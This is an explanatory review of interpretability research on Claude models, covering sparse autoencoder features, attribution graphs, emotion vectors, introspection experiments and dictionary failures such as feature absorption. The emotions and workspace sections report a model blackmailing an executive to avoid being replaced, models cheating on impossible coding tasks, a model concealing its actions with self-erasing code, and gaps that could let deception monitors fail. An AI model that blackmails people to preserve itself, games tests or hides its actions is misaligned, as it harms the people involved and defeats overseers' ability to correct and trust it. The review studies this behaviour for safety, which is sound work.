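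The team then defined "bar" as a function that only calls another function. The feature was active on "bar" when it called "foo", which adds, and inactive when it called "goo", which multiplies. Neither definition of "bar" contains a plus sign, and both programs define "foo" and "goo", so a feature that responded to nearby plus signs would respond the same way to both. To activate the feature only in the first case, Sonnet has to use the fact that "bar" calls "foo" and that "foo" adds.

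Templeton and colleagues also clamped the feature to five times its maximum while Sonnet worked out the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet normally answered 2, but with the feature clamped it answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

Sonnet gave the answer before the explanation, so it did not get to 3 by first writing the word "sum". But 3 is also the next number after 1 and 2, so an answer of 12 for 7 and 5 would have been more convincing.

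### Removing a feature

These steering experiments can't show whether Sonnet relies on the features in ordinary use. Even the negative clamp on the code error feature does much more than remove it, since it sets the activation to −5 times the feature's maximum rather than to zero. The team therefore ablated features on prompts where they were naturally active.

They set one feature to zero at one token and measured how much this changed the gap between the scores of two possible next tokens. One of the two is usually the right answer, and the other, the baseline, is a plausible alternative. Anything that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the gap.

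With 300 active features per token, a prompt of 15 tokens would need 4,500 ablations. Attribution, which multiplies a feature's activation by its effect per unit, needs only one run forwards and one backwards. Suppose a feature for the word "basketball" has an activation of 20 and each unit adds 0.01 to the gap, so its attribution is 0.2. A feature for California with a tenth of that activation, but an effect of 0.5 per unit, has an attribution of 1 and so matters five times as much.

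Attribution can misestimate the effect of ablating a feature because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron adds the activations of two features, subtracts 5 and turns negative results into zero. If the activations are 4 and 3, the neuron's output is 2. A small change in either activation changes the output by the same amount, so the features' attributions equal their activations, 4 and 3. But setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 2 to 0, so the true effect of each ablation is 2.

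This example also shows that ablation effects are not shares of the output, since the two effects add up to 4 and the output was only 2. The effects can also add up to less than the output when two features carry the same information. Removing either one might then change nothing, even though removing both would make the model fail, so a feature with no ablation effect may still be one the model uses.

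### John wants to be alone

In the team's simpler example, John says he wants to be alone right now, and the prompt ends with "John feels". The team compared the scores of "sad" and "happy".

The top two features by both attribution and ablation were one for a need or desire to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness feature was active on "John feels", before Sonnet had produced an emotion word. If we rank features by activation and ignore those that respond to the start of the text, the feature for wanting to be alone still comes first, but the next two respond to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". Those two fit the sentence but explain much less about how Sonnet arrived at "sad".

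### Where Kobe Bryant played basketball

The second example, "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", takes several steps to complete. Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and the capital of California is Sacramento. The prompt doesn't name the team, the city or the state. Sonnet got the answer right. Its most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals was Albany, so the researchers used Albany as the baseline.

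These were the five features with the largest ablation effects, in order, with the activation ranks that Templeton and colleagues reported:

| Feature | Rank by activation |
|---|---|
| Kobe Bryant | Not reported |
| California | 97th |
| Capitals | Not reported |
| Los Angeles | 162nd |
| Los Angeles Lakers | 70th |

The California feature ranked 97th by activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. Across this prompt and the one about John, ablation effects had a correlation of 0.81 with attributions and 0.12 with activations.

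Albany is also a state capital, so the capitals feature's effect would have cancelled out if it had raised the scores of all state capitals equally. It must have raised Sacramento's score relative to Albany's, presumably because later layers combined it with the information about California.

To check whether these features matter whenever Kobe Bryant comes up, the researchers asked for the biggest rival of the team he played for. The expected answer begins with "Boston", for the Boston Celtics. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as we would expect if Sonnet uses the state only when the question requires it. This result is among the best evidence in the paper that the model uses these features for what their labels describe.

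Templeton and colleagues admitted that the capital question was "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, ablation sometimes picked out broad features for trivia questions or places. The team suspected that these features help Sonnet name a city rather than finish the sentence with something true but useless, such as "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball". On some other prompts, the important features mostly described the words of the prompt or the coming answer, with no intermediate steps. The team suspected that most of the relevant computation there happened before or after the middle layer. Their preliminary results suggested that autoencoders trained at earlier or later layers can reveal intermediate steps in various other computations.

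*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports a more pessimistic result: most dictionary features had no causal effect on what the models computed. Those models were trained on artificial languages with fixed grammars, so the proportion may be different in Sonnet, and some features may have shown no effect because others could do the same job. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an active feature with a sensible label affects what the model computes.

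A feature's effect can also depend on the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that researchers should judge features by what ablating them does in different contexts. The rival question is a small test of this kind, and it shows that the Lakers feature matters for both questions about Bryant.

### From a list of features to a graph

Even in the Kobe Bryant example, the ablations don't show that Sonnet went from the Lakers to Los Angeles to California. All five features come from the same layer, so none of them can have caused another within that layer. Sonnet might have retrieved all the facts about Bryant at once.

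*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a method for following such steps across layers. It uses a cross-layer transcoder in place of a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's calculation. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

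The researchers replace all of the model's MLP neurons with these features. For a given prompt, they add error terms for whatever the features miss, so that the output exactly matches the original model's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The input to any feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. An attribution graph maps these contributions.

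To use invented numbers, suppose a Texas feature receives 6 from a Dallas feature, 2 from a feature for states and −1 from an error term. Its total input is 7, and halving the Dallas feature's activation would reduce that to 4. To measure influence over several steps, the researchers ignore the signs and turn each contribution into a share. Dallas supplies 6/9 of the Texas feature's input. If Texas supplies half of the input to the answer "Austin", and Dallas supplies another tenth directly, the total influence of Dallas on the answer is:

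6/9 × 1/2 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43

The full calculation adds up every path in the graph in this way. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features, tokens and errors, but reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only about 20%. They then manually group features with similar roles.

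To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of the ablation. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation did, which agrees with the Sonnet result.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The transcoder had 30 million features across all layers. One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completed with "Austin".

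In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features for saying a capital. The two paths meet at features for saying "Austin". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so Haiku seems to use a memorised association alongside the two-step route.

The researchers tested this by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their original activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for saying a capital, and Haiku named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give an answer that was not a capital.

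The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas question and activated the California features that had been active in the same question about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. It also shows that later layers can use the California features in a prompt that never mentions a Californian city. When the researchers inserted places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer.

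*ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, so the steps are not unique to Claude. The paper uses questions about capitals to test a system that automatically groups and describes the parts of a graph. Others can now build such graphs for open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a free software library used to train a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, in 17 hours on eight processors.

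### Adding 36 and 59

Sonnet's addition feature represents the fact that a function adds, but it doesn't show how Sonnet gets the sum. The graphs for Haiku partly explain how that model computes "36+59".

Haiku works along parallel paths. On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. On the others, features for the approximate size of each number lead to an estimate of the sum, around 92. Later features combine the last digit with the estimate to give 95.

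Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if Haiku had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. The same reasoning predicts 92 after suppressing the features for the 9, but Haiku's output was 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warned against reading too much into the exact numbers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses some of the same features in very different contexts that call for addition, so these features are abstract in much the same sense as the code error feature.

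### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

The method's largest gap is that it does not explain attention. It freezes the attention patterns, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why. When the researchers asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. It did not show how Haiku had recognised 1945 as the right year.

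The error terms are another gap, because nobody can interpret them. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost everything in the graph at those words was error, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's absence can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and it answers questions about famous people partly because other features suppress those features.

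The replacement may also work differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Some of the checks are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, a direct link between two features is almost certain to show up when researchers suppress the first one. Effects further along are more informative, especially changes in the model's answer.

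The features may be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. Features were also more specialised in larger transcoders. Grouping features by hand addresses this, but makes the result depend on the researchers' judgement. In the Dallas graph, for instance, one of the features grouped as Texas features responds to law and government in the state, which has little to do with the question.

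Finally, labels can be wrong even when a concept is clear. For addition, the team could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, the researchers had labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, because a 5 usually came next. It actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. No such plot exists for refusals or inner conflict, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

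## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concepts the model can report

The closest successor to the inner conflict experiment is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026), an Anthropic study of how a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, represents emotions. The researchers studied 171 emotion words, including "calm", "guilty" and "desperate", and tested whether the matching directions affect what the model does.

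### One direction for each emotion word

The team did not get these directions from a sparse autoencoder, which finds directions first and leaves people to label them. They started from the labels. Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. The researchers then ran the model on these stories and averaged its activation vectors from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Finally, they subtracted:

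emotion vector = average for that emotion − average for all emotions

Templeton and colleagues compared features with this kind of subtraction in 2024, but with only one or two examples per concept. Here each emotion had 1,200 stories on the same topics, so differences in topic should largely cancel out. To remove other incidental differences, the team found the directions along which activation vectors varied most on emotionally neutral text and removed them from the emotion vectors.

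Starting from labels makes it less likely that a label is badly wrong, but the method produces a vector for every word on the list, whether or not the model treats that word as a separate concept. It also can't find concepts that nobody thought to list.

### Comparison with human ratings

Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, point in similar directions. The 171 vectors differ most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounts for 26% of their variance. A second direction accounts for 15%. For the 45 emotions with ratings from a study of people, positions along the first direction had a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people rated each emotion, and positions along the second had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity.

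This did not surprise Sofroniew and colleagues, since a much simpler model of the same stories might show a similar pattern. They treated it as a check that the vectors were sensible.

Joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity, but the subtraction partly explains this. It makes the 171 vectors add up to zero, so some pairs have to point apart. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted the average for neutral text instead, and found no pair of opposite emotions with a negative similarity in any of the small open models tested. (Jeong also describes Anthropic's vectors as coming from sparse autoencoder features, which is incorrect.)

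Jeong took this as a difference between small models and Claude, but the choice of baseline could produce it. Suppose that all emotional text adds a vector s of length 1, that happiness also adds a vector h of length 0.7 at right angles to s, and that sadness adds −h instead. The cosine similarity of s + h and s − h is then (1 − 0.49)/(1 + 0.49), or about 0.34, which is close to Jeong's lowest figure for "happy" and "sad", 0.32. Subtracting the average of the two vectors, s, leaves h and −h, which have a similarity of −1.

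### When the vectors are active

Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors on 12 prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, meant to suggest desperation, a user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The vectors generally identified the intended emotion. Nobody had published a test of this kind for the inner conflict feature.

In another test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and wants help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. At the higher, life-threatening dose, the "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers even though the user was just as cheerful, so the vector seems to respond to the danger rather than to the user's mood.

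The emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a character or Claude. On prompts where Claude's reply should differ in emotion from the user's message, the vectors' readings during the reply correlated more strongly with readings just before it (0.87) than with readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). The researchers found no sign that the vectors keep a lasting record of Claude's own emotional state, although Claude's attention layers can use information from earlier tokens.

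### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

To find out whether the vectors affect choices, the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher if they activated the "blissful" vector (correlation 0.71) and lower if they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

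The researchers then steered the model on half of the activities, adding a vector only on the tokens that described them. The "blissful" vector raised these activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had picked an activity over another half the time, it would now pick it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences without steering.

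This is much better evidence than a single steered answer, because the team predicted many effects from activations and then measured them. By contrast, the directions in AxBench that were trained only to detect a concept were poor at steering. However, steering the description of an activity may change what the model takes the activity to be, rather than how it evaluates that activity.

The team also used a scenario in which the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), steering with "desperate"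 raised the blackmail rate and steering with "calm" lowered it.

Later papers give 72% and 0% for these effects but differ on what caused the 72%. Jeong attributes it to "desperate" alone, while Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, attribute it to raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together.

Moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. These effects fit the emotions better than we would expect if steering had merely damaged the model's judgement.

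In a second set of tests, the model faced programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Steering with "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering with "calm" made it cheat less. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, so a person reading only the text could have missed the influence of "desperate".

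### Emotions or situations?

The composed cheating also supports a different interpretation. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the "desperate" vector may represent a situation, such as running out of options, rather than an emotion. Stories about desperate people usually involve such situations, so averaging the model's activations over these stories captures both. As with the inner conflict feature, steering can't easily separate the two because it also pushes activations along nearby directions.

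Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, the "desperate" vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a way forward, even by cheating. Steering with either "paranoia" or "perfectionist" made the model more careful, although only the first is an emotion. Peiris also finds it odd that "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. This is a weaker point, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

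Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in two episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it was doing, once with code that erased itself. Anthropic reported that autoencoder features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active in these episodes, but gave no readings for the emotion vectors. If those readings were flat, monitoring emotions would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

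The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to Anthropic's term "functional emotions". Fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, but Goldenberg and Gross see only a change of output in Claude. They also note that the same emotion produces varying patterns of brain activity, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like knowledge of what fear means.

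They are right that the published experiments mainly measured outputs. But they also conclude that Claude's attention does not narrow, which those experiments did not test. A transformer computes its attention patterns from its activations, so steering with "afraid" could well change those patterns. Researchers could check whether attention shifts towards signs of danger.

These experiments don't establish whether a model that represents an emotion also feels it. Anthropic wrote that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything".

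### Asking Claude about an injected thought

A model might store a concept and act on it without being able to report it. Asking a steered model doesn't show whether it can report the concept, because steering makes the model talk about it either way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) tested whether models notice that someone has added a concept to their activations.

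Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

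Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting a thought, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the nine Claude models tested, which included Claude 3 Sonnet.

Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. Injecting a concept did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence against the idea that it makes the model say yes to anything. To test whether the model was claiming a detection just to mention the word, Lindsey used a prompt that let it talk about any concept after saying no, and it still succeeded in 18% of trials. Random vectors had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

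In most trials, the model failed to report the injected concept. With "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections produced behavior closer to that of Golden Gate Claude. With "vegetables" injected, for example, the model lost track of what it was and wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Without the explanation about injected thoughts, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

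### Noticing a concept and naming it

To succeed, a model has to notice that something is unusual and then name the concept. Later work on open models suggests that these are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 14%. When it named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time. If the model could identify the injected concept even roughly, we would expect its wrong answers to be related to that concept.

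The controls also show that some yes answers mean little. At one setting, Qwen answered yes in 29% of coherent trials when asked whether it felt as if it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often at the same setting, so a bias towards yes doesn't explain the whole result there, though it might at many other layers.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Google's Gemma 3 notices injected vectors. By default, a group of "gate" features promotes the answer "no". Injected vectors activate earlier features that suppress these gates, which lets the model say "yes". Before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Removing a direction involved in refusals from the finished model raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. So a model's denial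 that it notices anything may partly reflect how it learned to talk about itself.

These results leave open whether naming requires any introspection, because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. It usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to say it had meant it if the researchers had injected "bread" into its activations before the reply. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting the right word after the reply, was less effective. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations to judge what it intended.

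### A small set of concepts ready for words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers asked which of a model's representations it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues based their framework in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) on global workspace theory. The theory holds that most processing in the brain is unconscious, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when many processes can access it in a shared workspace. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) while the study was under way, and Anthropic revised its work partly in response to their questions.

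The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. They measured how a small change in the activation vector at that layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This average is a matrix, J. If x is an activation vector and uₜ is the list of weights that the model uses to score token t at the final layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

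score of token t = uₜ · (Jx) = vₜ · x

Here vₜ is the lens direction for token t. Attribution uses a similar gradient, but for one output on one prompt. The lens averages over many prompts to find directions that generally make the model more likely to output a word, perhaps much later.

Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 lens directions were typically active at once in the middle layers. Together, these directions explained at most 10% of the variance in activation vectors. The researchers describe them as a "small, privileged set" of representations and call the space of such small combinations of directions the J-space.

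To test whether the set is privileged, they made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held 6–7% of the variance, so it was about a quarter of the vector's length. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another, such as soccer with rugby. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

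This result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on words. The reasoning experiments are more informative. A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time. The switch from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the same kind of evidence.

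The same information can also affect the model without passing through this set. After Sonnet 4.5 had read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this set. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Sonnet 4.5 evidently had more than one representation of the language and used the reportable one only for some tasks.

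Removing the ten most active lens directions at each token also affected tasks unevenly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, but accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero when the researchers removed the directions across enough layers. A milder version made Claude's descriptions of both its own and other people's experiences flat and mechanical, so the result is evidence about how Claude writes about experience and doesn't show whether Claude has any.

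The researchers also returned to the blackmail scenario, this time with the released Sonnet 4.5. Directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active as the model read the emails. When the researchers removed about 27 of these directions, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

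The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and "Golden Gate Bridge" and "inner conflict" would probably have the same problem. The researchers have a preliminary extension for longer phrases. They also compared the lens with sparse autoencoder features and found that only a small fraction of the features' directions lie close to the J-space. Many of the others deal with grammar and similar routine processing. A model can therefore use a feature without being able to report it.

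## London boroughs and San Francisco: what the dictionaries missed or split

Two results from Sonnet cast doubt on the idea that features are the network's own units. If they were, a complete dictionary would have one for every concept the model uses, and a second dictionary would have the same ones. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the 34M dictionary they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They also found that one San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary split into two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M.

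### How common a concept has to be

To look for a borough's feature, the team gave Sonnet a prompt containing the borough's name, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Sonnet label each one. A person then judged whether any of the labels singled out that borough. A feature that ranked below fifth or had a poor label would not have counted, so the true share of boroughs with a feature could be somewhat higher than 60%.

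The gaps follow a pattern that search errors don't explain. The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name came up in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. The 34M dictionary has about 12 million live features, so a concept has roughly an even chance if it comes up once in 12 million tokens. In the 1M dictionary, it has to come up about once in a million tokens.

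Templeton and colleagues mentioned Zipf's law as a possible explanation for this rule but did not test it. The explanation is plausible because an autoencoder with room for F features lowers its average loss most by using them for the F most common concepts. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the nth most common item is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the rarest concept to get a feature has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/F.

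The rule suggests that training a complete dictionary would take far more computation. To include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live features, 83 times as many as the 34M dictionary has. If the autoencoder also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, it would need about 83 times as much text. Computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, so the total would be roughly 7,000 times as high.

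It is less clear whether the missing boroughs lack features because they were rare in the autoencoder's training text or because they were rare in Sonnet's. The two texts were very similar, so a borough that was rare in one was probably rare in the other. Sonnet may have a good direction for the borough that the dictionary missed because of the autoencoder's text, or it may never have formed a separate direction because of its own. Training a dictionary on text with many more mentions of the missing boroughs would help to settle this.

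### Concepts without a feature of their own

The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state together identify New York City. Features for London boroughs, west London and film studios would similarly do much to identify Ealing.

In such cases, the dictionary has no single number for the concept that a researcher could read or change. A researcher who turned up the west London feature to make Sonnet write about Ealing would probably make it write about Hounslow too. The part missing from the dictionary may also be in the reconstruction error.

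### Does a larger dictionary add concepts or divide old ones?

The San Francisco features illustrate feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Suppose half the texts about San Francisco are represented by the vector p + q and the other half by p − q, where p has length 1 and q has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to p. A single feature for p leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every text. Two features, for p + q and p − q, remove the error with only one feature active per text. Their cosine similarity is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6, which fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that the split features lie close to one another.

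Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. In the same neighbourhood, the 4M and 34M dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the 1M dictionary. Leask and colleagues told the two cases apart by adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they called stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried new information. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now counted twice.

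Researchers trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary was also particularly bad at reconstructing text containing these features, so it had missed some information.

Other features in the larger dictionaries were each close to several features in a smaller one, as "blue square" is to "blue" and "square". To study these, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 features in one dictionary. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four parts from a set of 2,304. The feature for rugby broke down into parts for sports, Ireland and words beginning with R, among others. A language model that saw only the labels of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the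 time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Many features in large dictionaries therefore have meaningful parts. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions, so the rugby feature may include something specific to rugby that its parts don't capture. Leask and colleagues studied only GPT-2 and a small Gemma model, with dictionaries far smaller than Sonnet's.

One reply is that splitting can reflect real levels of detail. A person can think of San Francisco as one place or as many neighbourhoods, and neither is wrong. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They didn't consider this a problem, since both features were easy to identify and either level of detail could be more useful. The two features for "green"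 in the earlier experiments with connections support this reply, because one affected naming colours and the other affected writing colour codes, a difference that a single feature would have hidden.

The reply works less well for "blue square". If colour and shape vary independently and later layers use them separately, the nine combinations let the autoencoder use one fewer active feature, but we learn nothing new about the network from them. Researchers therefore have to check whether later layers treat the narrower features differently. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

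### Features that go silent

Splitting is harmless if the narrower features together cover the same cases as the broad one. Chanin and colleagues found a worse problem they named absorption, in which a broad feature remains in the dictionary but stops responding to some of the cases it seems to cover.

Their main example comes from Gemma 2. One feature appeared to represent words starting with S, but it was inactive on the word "short". A second feature, for the word "short" in its various forms, was active instead. When the researchers set this second feature to zero, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. After they removed only the part of the feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature was therefore representing the first letter in place of the "starts with S" feature.

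This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation vector contains s + t. Using two separate features adds a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature that points along s + t reconstructs the vector just as well with an activation of √2, which adds a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore reduces the penalty by about 0.59λ each time it uses the single feature on "short" and switches off the broad "starts with S" feature.

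Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, absorption affected that pair but not the other two. In language models, absorption also occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the broad feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

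In Sonnet, too, the brain sciences feature was often inactive near the word "brain" while another feature was active. Absorption may be one reason, though nobody has tested the Sonnet features for it. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the general bridge feature stayed active alongside the specific one, so absorption was at most partial there.

Absorption is more troubling than a missing feature for anyone who wants to monitor a model, because the gaps are hard to see. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests, describes a feature that might respond to 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. A deception feature with gaps like this would look reliable in most checks. *SAEBench* also measures partial absorption, which Chanin and colleagues' test leaves out.

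Better training can reduce the problem. Matryoshka autoencoders contain small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, each trained to reconstruct the activation vectors by itself, so the small ones have to keep their broad features. Researchers at Google DeepMind considered this a substantial improvement. The problem was still open in June 2026, when *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the test from first letters to families of concepts. Changing the penalty alone cannot remove another limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together in the data, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

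### Training the same dictionary twice

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, so researchers can retrain it from different ones and see whether the same features appear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with several open models. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared if both its reading and writing directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

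In Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features, although both were trained on the same text in the same order. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

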